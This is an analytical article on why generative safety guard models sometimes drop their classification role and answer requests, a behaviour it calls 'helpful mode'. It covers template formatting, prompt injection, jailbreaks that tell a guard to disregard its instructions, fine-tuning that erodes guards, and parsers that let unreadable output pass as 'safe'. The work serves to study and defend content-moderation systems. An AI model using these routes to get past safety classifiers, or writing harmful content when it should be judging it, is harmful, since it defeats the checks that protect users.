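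A guard model that reverts to acting as an assistant might still refuse harmful requests, as chat models usually learn to do. If that training survives fine-tuning, many helpful-mode replies will be refusals or harmless chatter. On its page, IBM still tells users to keep strictly to the yes-or-no template, because departures from it "may lead to unexpected, potentially unsafe, or harmful outputs", and adds that adversarial attacks may have the same effect.

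The best evidence on this comes from guards that Young did not test. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guards with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, fine-tuned from its openly available chat models, gpt-oss. OpenAI recommends the guards only for classification, but because anyone can download them and chat with them, it also tested them as chatbots. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the results with those of the original models.

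All scores below are percentages, and higher is better. The second and third rows are plain averages of the categories OpenAI lists.

| Test as a chatbot | gpt-oss-120b | Guard, 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Guard, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 14 languages, at high reasoning effort | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| No unsafe reply to difficult forbidden requests (11 categories) | 88.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
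| No unsafe reply to known jailbreaks (4 categories) | 98.6 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| Resists a user's attempt to override the system's instructions | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Withholds a phrase that the developer has forbidden | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |

The exam scores show that the guards can still answer questions about as well as the models they came from. Guard training took away almost none of their ability as assistants, as one would expect from the token-by-token account.

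The guards also kept most of their refusal training. OpenAI describes them as generally on par with the original models, and the average results mostly support this. But both guards did worse than their originals in nine of the 11 categories of difficult requests, and some drops were larger than the average. The larger guard gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of requests for self-harm instructions, up from 9.0% for its original. The smaller guard did so for 34.3% of requests about violent crime, up from 25.6%.

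The last two rows of the table are more troubling. They test whether the model follows a system or developer rule when a user tries to get round it. OpenAI had trained the guards specifically to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, but they obeyed the rules less often than the original models did. The smaller guard withheld the forbidden phrase in only 43.9% of cases, down from 66.1% for the original model. (OpenAI's table labels that column "120b" a second time, presumably by mistake.) But the larger guard got much better at keeping its system prompt secret, going from 83.2% to 99.3%. OpenAI doesn't know why the guards tend to do worse and calls for more research.

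OpenAI ran these tests without a moderation template, so the results show how a guard behaves once it is acting as an assistant, not how often it would abandon a classification task. They bear on the second condition for harm, that the text is harmful once the guard has dropped its role. Even for that condition, the figures may be too optimistic, because the prompts most likely to make a guard answer are probably not a random sample of harmful requests. Many are jailbreaks, which are written to defeat refusals.

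Starting from a chat model may therefore have opposite effects on two of the conditions. If Young is right, it makes the guard more likely to answer. But it also gives the guard some training in refusing. A guard built from a pretrained model may never have had that training, so it might answer rarely but do more damage when it does. Nemotron-Safety-8B's two printed replies are consistent with this, since one was ordinary customer service and the other was a boast with no usable information, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

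OpenAI's guards also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which most of Young's don't. OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on this reasoning, and warns that it can include invented material and language that doesn't reflect the policy. Such a guard writes free text on every request, even when it works properly, so free text alone isn't a sign of helpful mode.

### When someone fine-tunes the guard again

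An operator may train a guard further to suit a particular business, and Meta's page on Llama Guard 3 1B links to a guide for doing this. Hossain and colleagues studied whether such training could damage a guard even when none of the new data is harmful. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, each on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions paired with helpful responses. The training was brief, at fewer than 200 updates.

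They describe this as a simulation of adapting a guard to a new field, but a hospital or bank would normally do that by training the guard on more verdicts, about medical or financial messages. Alpaca contains no verdicts and trains a model to do what a user asks. The experiment is therefore closer to a deliberate attempt to turn guards back into assistants, and one might expect helpful mode to result.

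The test afterwards used 20 harmful prompts. A keyword search sorted each output into refusal, compliance (harmful content) or neither, which the researchers call "ambiguous".

| Guard | Refused, before → after | Complied, before → after | Ambiguous, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 15% → 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 5% → 10% | 90% → 75% |
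| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 65% → 90% |

After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian stopped refusing but did not start complying. Hossain and colleagues interpret its ambiguous outputs as incoherent, off-topic text. If they are right, the model abandoned its role as a guard without entering helpful mode. They suggest that guards store the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a few directions in their hidden states, which makes them efficient but fragile.

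However, "refusal" is a strange thing to measure in a classifier, because a working guard labels harmful requests rather than declining them. By this measure, the original Llama Guard 3 8B was ambiguous on 18 of the 20 prompts and refused only one, and the extra training tripled its refusals. The keyword search probably didn't recognise "unsafe" as a refusal. The paper doesn't list its keywords, include any of the outputs or specify whether the prompts went into each guard's moderation template, so it's hard to know what the 85% for Granite Guardian measures.

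The internal measurements also raise the possibility that the training run was faulty. After the fine-tuning, the distance between Granite Guardian's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, and so was the similarity between its new hidden states and its old ones. A guard that had turned into an assistant would still process different requests differently. Every such measure was zero, as it would be if the last layer were returning only zeros, which can happen when training breaks down numerically. If that happened here, the collapse came from a fault in one training run and has little to do with the fragility of guards in general.

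Twenty prompts are also too few to rule out helpful mode. Young found helpful mode in IBM's 5B guard at a rate of about 11%, and a guard that complied with harmful prompts at that rate would have roughly a 10% chance of complying with none out of 20. The fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance, whatever those refusals were, but the absence of compliance in 20 prompts is much weaker evidence that the guard never complies.

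Another of their tests suggests that WildGuard did start answering requests again. On harmful requests from four public collections, the attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3 8B, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the Alpaca training. If "success" means that WildGuard wrote something harmful, training on harmless instructions nearly doubled how often it did so. But the original WildGuard's 9.2% is surprising because Young found no helpful mode in it. Llama Guard may have flagged some good verdicts because of the harmful requests beside them.

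Hossain and colleagues also propose a remedy, an extra penalty during fine-tuning:

1. Before the new training starts, run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guard, and find the directions in its hidden states that best separate the two groups.
2. During training, measure how far the hidden states for those prompts have moved along these directions.
3. Add the squared movement to the quantity that training tries to minimise, with more weight on the directions where the hidden states are largest.
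4. Strengthen the penalty when the new data pull against it, and relax it when they don't.

With the penalty in place, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts after the Alpaca training. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning, but its refusal rate recovered only to 20%, compared with 35% originally. The paper doesn't state whether the 20 test prompts were separate from the 80 used for the penalty, and any overlap would make these results look better than they should.

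The penalty protects the guard's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but that ability is separate from its habit of writing verdicts. A guard could recognise a request for a scam email as harmful and write the email anyway. The repaired Granite Guardian complied with one of the 20 harmful prompts, while the original complied with none. One prompt is too little evidence to support a conclusion, but a developer worried about helpful mode would need a penalty that also keeps the first token a verdict.

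## How the text under review comes to be treated as an instruction

A guard that can still answer questions usually writes a verdict instead, and its input largely determines which it does. A chat assistant receives a question by itself and answers it, whereas a generative guard receives the question with a policy and a task. Software joins all three into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them. *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, NVIDIA's documentation page for a guard it released in November 2025, describes the input as "a single text prompt" containing the user's message, the assistant's reply and the policy. Because the model has no separate input for the material it judges, only the formatting, and what the model learned about that formatting in training, separates the question from the task.

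### The Llama Guard template, part by part

Suppose a Llama Guard 3 model has to judge the laptop question from earlier, "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the software should build the input in this order:

1. **Role header.** Special tokens mark the start of the text and open a message from the "user". Everything in steps 2 to 5 belongs to this one message.
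2. **Task.** One sentence instructs the guard to check the user's messages for unsafe content under the policy that follows. For an output guard, the software puts "Agent" here in place of "User".
3. **Categories.** A pair of tags encloses a list of 13 kinds of harm, from violent crimes to false information about elections. The 8B guard has a fourteenth, the abuse of code interpreters. Operators can list the names alone or add a description to each.
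4. **Conversation.** Another pair of tags encloses the laptop question, with the label "User:" in front of it.
5. **Closing request.** The guard must assess only the last message, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second.
6. **Change of turn.** Special tokens end the user's message and open the assistant's, where the guard writes "safe".

The word "user" has two meanings in this input. In step 1 it means the role attached to a message that the operator's software wrote, and in step 4 it means the person with the frozen program. The policy and the question are in the same "user" message, so the role header doesn't distinguish them.

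The tags in steps 3 and 4 have to do that job, but they are weaker than special tokens. A special token is a single vocabulary entry reserved for marking structure, and software can prevent users from entering one. Meta explains that the tags around the conversation "are not special tokens, but are normal text". A user can therefore type the same characters, and the guard cannot tell a copy from the original with certainty. The Llama Guard 4 edition of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the same template structure and the same note.

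Meta's rules also mean that an output guard reads the user's request. The software must leave out the assistant's reply when the guard judges a user's message, but it must include the request as context when the guard judges a reply. A request that can make a guard answer it may therefore reach both the input guard and the output guard, even though the output guard is supposed to judge only the reply.

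Other developers mark the text differently. NVIDIA's template for its reasoning guard puts the labels "Human user" and "AI assistant" on their own lines, with no tags around the conversation. IBM's template for Granite Guardian 3.2-5B puts markers around the user's message, then defines the risk, and ends with a question that the guard must answer "Yes" or "No".

IBM has since changed its approach, as described in *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, its page for a guard from April 2026. The text under review now goes in as a real chat message, and the software adds the criteria and scoring rule as a final "user" message. One of IBM's examples, which checks a message for personal information, therefore has two user messages in a row, the first from the person under review and the second from the operator.

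The scoring rule in that example refers to the assistant's last text. The example contains no assistant text, but IBM still expects the guard to answer "yes". So the guard has learned to write a score when it sees a block in this format, and can't simply be following the template's wording.

### The same question without its wrapper

The laptop question is harmless in all three inputs below. The last column lists what one would expect from a guard built on a chat model, not test results.

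| What the software sends | What comes just before the guard's output | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| The full template with the question inside | The request for a verdict | "safe" |
| The policy in a system message, then the question as the user's message | The question | "safe", or advice on closing the program |
| The question alone as the user's message | The question | Advice on closing the program |

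A system message is a block of instructions that the operator's software places before the conversation. In the second input, the guard still receives the policy and the task, but the question is now a separate message, and no closing request follows it. The third input doesn't mention a verdict. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, this is essentially the input that Meta's original chat model receives when someone asks it for help. Guard training may still make the model write "safe", but only if the effect of that training extends to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

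How easily a developer can make this mistake depends on the guard. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B comes with a file that adds the wrapper automatically when an application uses the standard function for formatting chats. The Hugging Face page for *granite-guardian-3.2-5b-exl2*, a compressed copy of the model, states that answering only "Yes" or "No" is intended behaviour. Sending the laptop question to this guard as an ordinary chat message should therefore produce "No". NVIDIA's sample code for Nemotron-Safety-8B fills in the template in a separate step, so a developer who skips that step sends the bare question.

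### Mistakes that users have reported

In *Seems not working correctly?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called jamie-de complained that Llama Guard 3 1B labelled even a request about making bombs as "safe". The user added that when the model did write "unsafe", the category made no sense, and that the larger 8B guard seemed to work. Someone from Meta asked for examples, and jamie-de replied that it was a user error because the template hadn't been applied correctly.

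The other case involved official code. In *Given example code results in S1*, MarktHart reported that the published example for Llama Guard 2 returned the category for violent crimes when it should have returned "safe". Meta reproduced the error and traced it to the way the example built the input. Another of Meta's examples worked, and Hugging Face's team corrected the faulty one in April 2024. MarktHart had also obtained the right verdict by running the same code in float16, a different format for storing the model's numbers. Changing the format normally shifts the probabilities only slightly, so the malformed input had probably made the two verdicts almost equally likely.

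Both mistakes made the guards less reliable at choosing the right label, but they still wrote labels and did not enter helpful mode. Both were Llama Guards, a family in which Young found no helpful mode, so these cases don't show what a similar mistake would do to the two affected models.

IBM connects harmful output with using a guard outside its yes-or-no template. The page for Granite Guardian 4.1 twice repeats the 3.2-5B page's warning against such use. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, the page where Ollama users can download the guard, has a shorter version. IBM also cautions that the reasoning Granite Guardian 4.1 can write before its score may contain unsafe content.

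The wording of the main warning predates Young's preprint by about 13 months, so it was not a response to him. IBM Research used it for version 3.0, released in October 2024, and it also appears in IBM's general documentation for the family. IBM gives no example or rate, so the warning shows that its developers considered harmful output possible, but not that they had seen it. The warning also lists two possible causes, departing from the template and adversarial attacks, and Young's test may have involved both.

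### Whether Young's prompts caused the failures

Young writes that he gave each guard "model-specific system prompts" designed to elicit verdicts. He doesn't print them, so it's unclear how closely they followed the official templates. If he means "system prompt" literally, his inputs resembled the second row of the table above, with the text under review as the user's whole message. But people use the term loosely. For example, NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, a documentation page for the same Nemotron guard, describes the safety rules as part of the system prompt.

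Young may have prompted Qwen3Guard with custom wording instead of the official template, because the sample output includes an explanatory sentence. The guard's official output format is a safety label followed by a category of harm, so that template probably wouldn't have produced the sentence.

However, the wrapper can't have been missing altogether. Nemotron-Safety-8B correctly passed 89.8% of the harmless prompts. Most of these prompts were ordinary questions and requests that a chat model would have answered, so something in the input must have made Nemotron write verdicts instead.

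Young also ran a more directly relevant test, in which he gave each of five guards all 1,445 prompts in seven styles, six modelled on the formats of particular guards and one generic. The figures below are the percentages of prompts each guard judged correctly.

| Guard | Main test | Its own style | Worst style | Best style | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
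| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7 | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4 | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

Each guard's score with its own style is within a point of its score in the main test, which suggests that Young used much the same prompts in both. Oddly, no guard did best with its own style, and two did worst with it, though for those two the whole range is only 14 to 17 prompts.

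Young interprets the small ranges as a sign that Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 3.3-8B had learned general concepts of safety that don't depend on the wording of the prompt. Formatting could instead explain the small range, at least for Granite Guardian. In IBM's sample code for version 3.3, the standard formatting function adds the official wrapper. If Young's prompts went through that function, all seven styles may have reached the guard inside the same wrapper, and the test would have varied very little.

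Nemotron-Safety-8B matters most here because it was the only one of the five that had gone into helpful mode. Its accuracy varied by 6.8 points, or about 98 prompts, and between 13% and 21% of its outputs had no readable verdict. Young takes this as evidence that the model struggles with formats other than its own. But Young doesn't give the rate for each style, so it's unclear whether the range covers all seven styles or only the six that aren't NVIDIA's. If it covers all seven, at least 13% of outputs, or about 188, were unreadable even in NVIDIA's style. That is close to the 197 or so helpful-mode replies in the main test, so the wrong template would be a poor explanation for those replies. If it covers only the other six, we can't tell from it how the model did in NVIDIA's style.

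Young left Granite Guardian 3.2-5B out of the seven-template test because IBM's 3.3-8B guard was already included. But the 8B guard had stayed in role in the main test, so its stability does not show how the 5B guard would react. A template mistake is somewhat less likely for the 5B guard because Young loaded every model with its default configuration, which for this guard includes the official wrapper, provided he used the standard formatting function. NVIDIA's sample code for Nemotron-Safety-8B has no such safeguard. Young's prompts are therefore a credible partial cause of the failure in NVIDIA's guard and a less likely one in IBM's 5B guard, but only a rerun with the official templates would settle the matter.

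Even if the prompts caused some of the failures, operators would still have reason to worry. Template mistakes are easy to make, as Meta's own faulty example shows, and a product that uses the wrong template could go into helpful mode for the same reason.

### Prompt injection as an explanation

Young compares helpful mode to prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. Attackers often hide these instructions in a web page or document that an assistant will read. A guard is unusually exposed to this attack because it is used to check hostile text.

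Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted users' text straight into commands. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately. A language model can't separate them this way because it processes both as one sequence with the same weights. Ranking messages, so that the operator's instructions override a user's, is only a partial substitute. Ranking can't protect the Llama Guard template, where the policy and the text under review share one message. It also depends on training, and the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models broke a developer's rule more often than not, despite being trained to rank messages.

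Researchers call a model's ability to keep the two apart instruction-data separation. One way to measure it is to take a harmless test instruction, such as ending the output with a particular word, and put it first in the task and then in the material:

separation = (instructions followed in the task but ignored in the material) / (instructions followed in the task)

Suppose a model follows 80 out of 100 test instructions when they are in the task, and ignores 60 of those 80 when they are in the material. Its separation score is 60/80, or 0.75. The measure excludes the other 20 because a model shouldn't get credit for ignoring an instruction it can't follow even in the task. This makes the measure hard to apply to guards, since a guard that writes only verdicts may follow too few of the test instructions in the task for the score to be meaningful.

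Prompt injection fits one of Young's four printed examples well. The jailbreak that gave Nemotron-Safety-8B an unrestricted persona contained an explicit instruction to disregard earlier instructions, and the guard followed it. The other three examples contain no such instruction. The question about how a business verifies transactions doesn't mention instructions, rules or roles. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B answered it as if the question had been put to it, without an attacker having to override its task.

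### How a guard may mistake who is speaking

This could result from how the model is trained. In pretraining, a language model learns from documents that mostly have no role markers, so it must predict from the wording whether a question, a reply or something else comes next. Chat training then adds markers for the user and the assistant. In ordinary chats, requests appear in the user's messages and answers in the assistant's, so the markers and the wording nearly always agree. A model can therefore learn to rely on either one.

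In a moderation template, the text under review may be worded like a live request, but the tags and the task mark it as a quotation. Guard training teaches the model to go by the tags and the task. If the training examples included few requests of a certain kind, though, the wording may still influence the first token more, and the guard starts to answer. This would explain why an innocent question can cause helpful mode, but it remains a conjecture, since Young didn't examine the internal workings of either affected guard.

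If being addressed leads a safety model to answer a prompt instead of judging it, role-play and business prompts should produce more missing verdicts than research prompts. A role-play prompt gives the model a part to play and invites the next line. A business prompt often addresses the model as a company and asks about "your" procedures. A research prompt is more likely to ask for a general description.

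Young doesn't break down helpful mode by framing, but his error table allows a rough check. For each type of harmful prompt, subtracting the false negatives from the total errors gives the number of outputs with no readable verdict. His percentages are consistent with combined results from nine guards.

| Type of harmful prompt | Prompts | Outputs with no readable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from TrustAIRLab | 401 | 11.0% |
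| Jailbreaks from jackhhao | 299 | 9.8% |
| Business framing | 28 | 9.5% |
| Research framing | 47 | 2.8% |
| Social engineering | 10 | 2.2% |

The first four rows match the prediction fairly well. Role-plays are common in the two jailbreak collections, and guards failed to give a readable verdict more than three times as often on both the jailbreak prompts and the business prompts as on the research prompts. The last row, social engineering, doesn't match. These prompts plead with the reader for help, so they address someone as directly as business prompts do, but only two of the 90 guard outputs lacked a verdict.

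The numbers are also small. The business figure is 24 outputs out of 252, and since there were 28 business prompts, a single guard could have produced all 24. Some of the missing verdicts were probably garbled labels, not answers. Length may also be a cause. Jailbreaks found online tend to be much longer than a single question, and a long text puts more distance between the task at the top of a template and the place where the guard starts writing.

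## What the surrounding software does when no verdict comes back

When a guard answers a request instead of classifying it, its parser receives prose where it expected a label. The parser still has to return a decision, because the product must either forward the request or refuse it.

Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. The guard should write "unsafe", but it goes into helpful mode and writes "Dear customer, to keep your account safe, please confirm your details today." Whether the request goes through depends on how the software parses this output and what it does if it finds no verdict.

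### Three ways to read the same output

The strictest method is an exact match, which compares the whole output with a list of permitted labels. The email isn't on the list, so the parser treats the verdict as missing and applies the developer's default, which is either to allow the request (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

A parser that searches for a label anywhere in the output will find "safe" in "keep your account safe" and allow the request. This happens even if the parser is set to fail closed, because that setting applies only when the search finds nothing. If the guard had warned customers that their accounts were "unsafe", the same parser would have blocked the request. Young's parser also searched for keywords that suggest refusal or permission, so it may have counted some answers as verdicts.

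The third method ignores the text and computes a score from token probabilities. Suppose the guard's labels are "yes" for unsafe and "no" for safe. For the bank email, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.03, with the other 0.95 on tokens that would open an answer. The usual score is the share of "yes" within the two labels:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.40

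An example in Mellea's *Safety guardrails*, a guide to a programming library that can run checks with IBM's models, blocks a request if the score is 0.5 or more and otherwise proceeds. A score of 0.40 therefore lets the request through. The score doesn't show that the two verdict labels have a combined probability of only 0.05, since probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 would produce the same score. Swapping the labels' actual probabilities, 0.02 and 0.03, would raise the score to 0.60 and the product would block the request, so a difference of one percentage point decides the outcome. Constrained decoding, which would force the guard to write one of the two labels, has the same weakness.

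The software can avoid this by checking the verdict probability first and treating anything below, say, 0.9 as a missing verdict. It could also allow a request only if P(no) itself is above 0.5. Here P(no) is 0.03, so the software would block the request.

| How the software reads the output | Notices the missing verdict? | If set to fail open | If set to fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Yes | Allows | Blocks |
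| Keyword search | No | Allows | Allows |
| Score alone | No | Allows | Allows |
| Score plus a minimum verdict probability | Yes | Allows | Blocks |

If the product reads only the probabilities, the model never writes the scam email, so the only harm helpful mode can cause is a wrong decision.

### The price of failing closed

Failing closed blocks harmless requests as well as harmful ones whenever the guard's output is unreadable. Young's figures for Granite Guardian 3.2-5B roughly indicate how often harmless requests would be blocked this way, if the outputs missing from his totals were the ones without a readable verdict.

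| Handling of missing verdicts | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Fail closed | 87.5% | 34.3% |

Failing closed is clearly better on his mostly harmful prompts. But suppose a shop's chatbot receives 10 harmful requests in every 1,000. At these rates, failing closed would stop about 4 more harmful requests, some of which the main model might have refused anyway, and turn away about 85 more innocent customers. A shop could reasonably decide that stopping those requests isn't worth losing that many customers, while a service for children might decide that it is.

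A carelessly written list of labels does more harm when the parser requires an exact match. Llama Guard, for example, puts its category codes on a second line, so a parser that accepts only the single word "unsafe" would reject a valid verdict. This does no damage if the parser fails closed, since the product should block the request anyway, but if it fails open, the product allows a request that the guard correctly flagged.

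### What NVIDIA's toolkit does

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's software library for putting checks around a main model. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, the library's ready-made keyword parser takes "safe" or "no" to mean that content is safe, and "unsafe" or "yes" to mean that it is unsafe. The bank email contains "safe" and none of the other three words, so these rules let the request through.

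"Yes" and "no" are risky keywords because they are so common in ordinary replies. A guard that was about to comply with a harmful request would get it allowed if it began with "No problem" but blocked if it began with "Yes, of course". NVIDIA doesn't specify which keyword takes priority when several appear, which can matter even when the guard works properly. For example, NVIDIA's sample template for Google's ShieldGemma asks for "Yes" or "No" followed by step-by-step reasoning, and a correct answer such as "Yes, this request is not safe" contains keywords for both decisions.

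The reference page for the parser, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, also contradicts itself. It defines a result of "True" as safe, but in a note about reusing the parser for another task, "True" means unsafe. A developer who relied on the note could reverse every decision.

The toolkit is more cautious when a guard returns nothing at all. A guard that reasons before giving its verdict can run out of tokens and return an empty output, which NVIDIA says the parser typically treats as unsafe. The parser for NVIDIA's reasoning guard, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, also reports content as harmful if it can't find the expected field.

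However, NVIDIA's setup guide for that guard, *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, contains a sample parser that fails open. The sample is for developers who have renamed the output fields, and a comment near its end reads "Default to safe if parsing fails". If they copy the sample, their software will fail open instead of closed, even though the guard is the same. The sample also accepts the field anywhere in the output, so if the guard repeated a line from the user's message that was in the right format, the parser would read it as a verdict.

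Nemotron-Safety-8B, the NVIDIA guard that went into helpful mode, has a stricter output format. NVIDIA specifies a small record in JSON, a standard format for structured data, whose "User Safety" field must contain "safe" or "unsafe". The bank email isn't valid JSON, so a parser that requires this format can detect that the verdict is missing. A developer who used the keyword parser instead would lose that protection.

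The toolkit's default limit on output length has also changed. In version 0.17.0, NVIDIA's code limited a guard to three tokens by default, so a guard in helpful mode would have written something like "Dear customer," and stopped. The default in NVIDIA's newer documentation is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Reasoning guards need the extra room, but it is also enough for a complete scam email or fairly detailed instructions.

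### What Mozilla.ai's toolkit does

How Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library handles a missing verdict depends on the guard. Its parser for Llama Guard 3 checks only for the word "unsafe", so the bank email, a blank output and a string of random words would all pass.

The library is stricter with WildGuard. If the verdict on a request is missing, the library blocks the request and adds a "parse_failure" flag to the result. It does the same when it can't read the verdict on a reply, so that the reply is "never silently passed as safe", according to *WildGuard*, the library's page on that guard. The library's pages *Nemotron Content Safety* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* describe the same approach for NVIDIA's reasoning guard and OpenAI's guards.

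All these guards return their results in the same format, which *Types*, the library's description of its data formats, presents as a way to swap guards without changing the application's code. But "valid" means that the text was classified as harmless when the guard is WildGuard, and only that the word "unsafe" didn't appear in its output when the guard is Llama Guard. An operator who replaces WildGuard with Llama Guard therefore goes from failing closed to failing open without changing the code that uses the result.

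This swap may pose little practical risk, because Young found no helpful mode in any Llama Guard. But the parser would also pass other kinds of failed output. The library leaves the score field empty for all four guards, so an application can't use it to check the verdict probability.

### Who gets to read the guard's text

A wrong decision does damage even when nobody reads the bank email, as is the case in many products. NVIDIA's code for version 0.17.0 passes only the decision and a list of violated policies to the rest of the application. If the product blocks the request, the user sees a stock message, by default "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

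The any-guardrail library keeps the guard's raw output in its "explanation" field, even when the library fails closed. If an application prints "Blocked:" followed by the explanation, the user normally sees a short list of WildGuard's verdicts. If WildGuard wrote the bank email instead, the library would detect the missing verdict and block the request from reaching the main model, but the application would print the email. If the library failed open, the application would forward the request and might never display the explanation. A product that fails closed should therefore show a fixed message, at least whenever the parse-failure flag is set.

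Some products show generated text after a failed check instead of a fixed refusal. Slack says its AI features usually guide users "back to safety via AI-generated responses". It doesn't mention a guard model writing these responses, and the main model may well write them, so this isn't evidence that guard text reaches Slack's users.

Harmful text can also reach people less visibly, through logs. NVIDIA's code registers every call to the guard with the library's logging system. If an operator's logs include the guard's output, staff could read the email long after the product has discarded it. This would do much less harm than sending the email to a victim, and without the record the operator might never discover the problem.

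The text can also reach outsiders if they can send requests directly to the guard. NVIDIA's setup guide runs its reasoning guard as a separate server that accepts requests in the same format as many chat models. The NeMo library adds the moderation template to each request and parses the reply. Someone who could reach the server directly could leave out the template and read the raw reply. In the guide, the library contacts the server on the developer's own machine, so the operator would have to expose it to the internet by mistake. Developers can reach Nemotron-Safety-8B without such a mistake, because NVIDIA offers a hosted version for them to try.

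### When a design passes the text on deliberately

In Guardian-as-an-Advisor (April 2026), the main model reads the guard's text by design. The product forwards a request unchanged only if GuardAdvisor, the guard that Huang and colleagues trained for this purpose, labels it exactly "harmless". Otherwise, the product puts the guard's explanation in front of the request.

"Otherwise" covers harmful requests and harmless ones where the guard flags a problem, such as confusing typos or a question the main model can't answer honestly. The prompt template printed in the paper differs slightly from this description, because it places the guard's entire output after the request and introduces it as the guard's suggestions.

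Neither version covers a missing label. If a developer followed either one literally, the bank email would fall under "otherwise", since it isn't the label "harmless". The main model would then receive a request for a scam email together with a draft of one, presented as advice from a safety system. It might still refuse, but the draft could make it more likely to comply. Nobody has reported this happening, and developers could prevent it by blocking any request the guard doesn't label.

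It is unclear how likely GuardAdvisor is to leave out its label. Huang and colleagues built it from a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Young suspects that building safety models this way causes helpful mode. But the last stage of training rewarded an output only if it contained exactly one valid label and an explanation consistent with it, which should discourage free-form answers.

The paper also includes a mathematical argument that the design is nearly as safe as blocking. In simplified form, it is

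R(advisor) ≤ R(blocking) + β

Here R is the expected harm from the product's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the maximum probability that the main model gives an unsafe reply after the guard has advised it to refuse. Huang and colleagues expect β to be very small because the guard's explanation of the danger should make the main model more likely to refuse. That is plausible when the guard works, but in helpful mode the guard's text doesn't explain any danger and may contain part of the harmful answer, so there is no reason to expect the main model to refuse more often.

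Testing β would help, but only up to a point. The paper gives a formula for the largest gap to expect between the true rate and the rate measured on N flagged requests, at 95% confidence:

gap = √(ln(40) / 2N)

For 1,000 requests, the gap is about 0.043, so the true rate of unsafe replies could be as high as 4.3% even if the main model refused every request. That rate is an average over the kinds of requests in the test, and an attacker can search for the few on which the main model fails. Huang and colleagues don't give a measured value for β. In their comparison of replies with and without GuardAdvisor's advice, judges preferred the advised reply 63% of the time on tests of robustness and 69% on tests of honesty. Those tests used harmless requests, so they support the claim that advice makes replies more useful, but not that β is small.

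They also suggest forcing the main model to refuse whenever the guard labels a request harmful. The bound then holds with β equal to zero, but the product goes back to blocking requests, which the advisor was meant to improve on. This rule still wouldn't cover cases where the guard's output has no label.

### Is helpful mode worse than a false negative?

Young calls helpful mode "a qualitatively different and more severe failure than mere classification errors". He argues that the newly written text turns a defensive tool into a means of attack.

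One reply to Young is that text nobody reads can't harm anyone. Whether this reply works depends on who receives the text and how the parser handles the missing verdict. The table compares helpful mode with a false negative on the same harmful request.

| What the product does with the request | Nobody uses the guard's text | A user or the main model receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| Allows it | About as bad | Worse, if the text is harmful |
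| Blocks it | Less bad | Depends on what the text contains |

A product that shows fixed refusals and discards the guard's output belongs in the middle column, where Young's claim is wrong. If the parser also fails closed, helpful mode is better than a false negative, because the main model never receives the request. Young is right about products in the top right cell, which allow the request and also pass on a harmful text. An advisor that treated the bank email as a suggestion would be one. A product that blocks the request but prints the guard's output as its explanation belongs in the bottom right cell. That could be as bad as a false negative if the output is a simple scam email, but would probably be less bad if it is a vague or incomplete answer.

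Another reply is that criminals don't need to trick a company's guard, because they can download the same guard and run it themselves, or do the same with Meta's chat model, from which NVIDIA built Nemotron-Safety-8B. This is a strong argument about determined attackers, who gain very little from a few hundred words they could have generated at home.

The argument is weaker when the person at risk isn't an attacker. Someone in distress who asks a support chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to download a guard model, but will read whatever the chatbot displays. The argument also doesn't apply to a guard that a company trained itself and keeps private. And if the guard's text goes into the main model's prompt, the attacker may want to influence that model, and running a copy of the guard at home wouldn't do that.

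Helpful mode is easier for operators to detect than a false negative. Software can count missing verdicts automatically, as long as the parser doesn't read the guard's prose as a verdict. A false negative looks exactly like a correct "safe", so someone has to judge the request again to find it.

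## Other safety components that produce the content they screen for

In helpful mode, a guard accidentally writes an answer when the operator wanted a label. Other safety components are designed to write text, and some only return scores that other software uses to decide what a model should write. These components can also produce harmful content, though usually for different reasons.

### Guards that explain their verdicts

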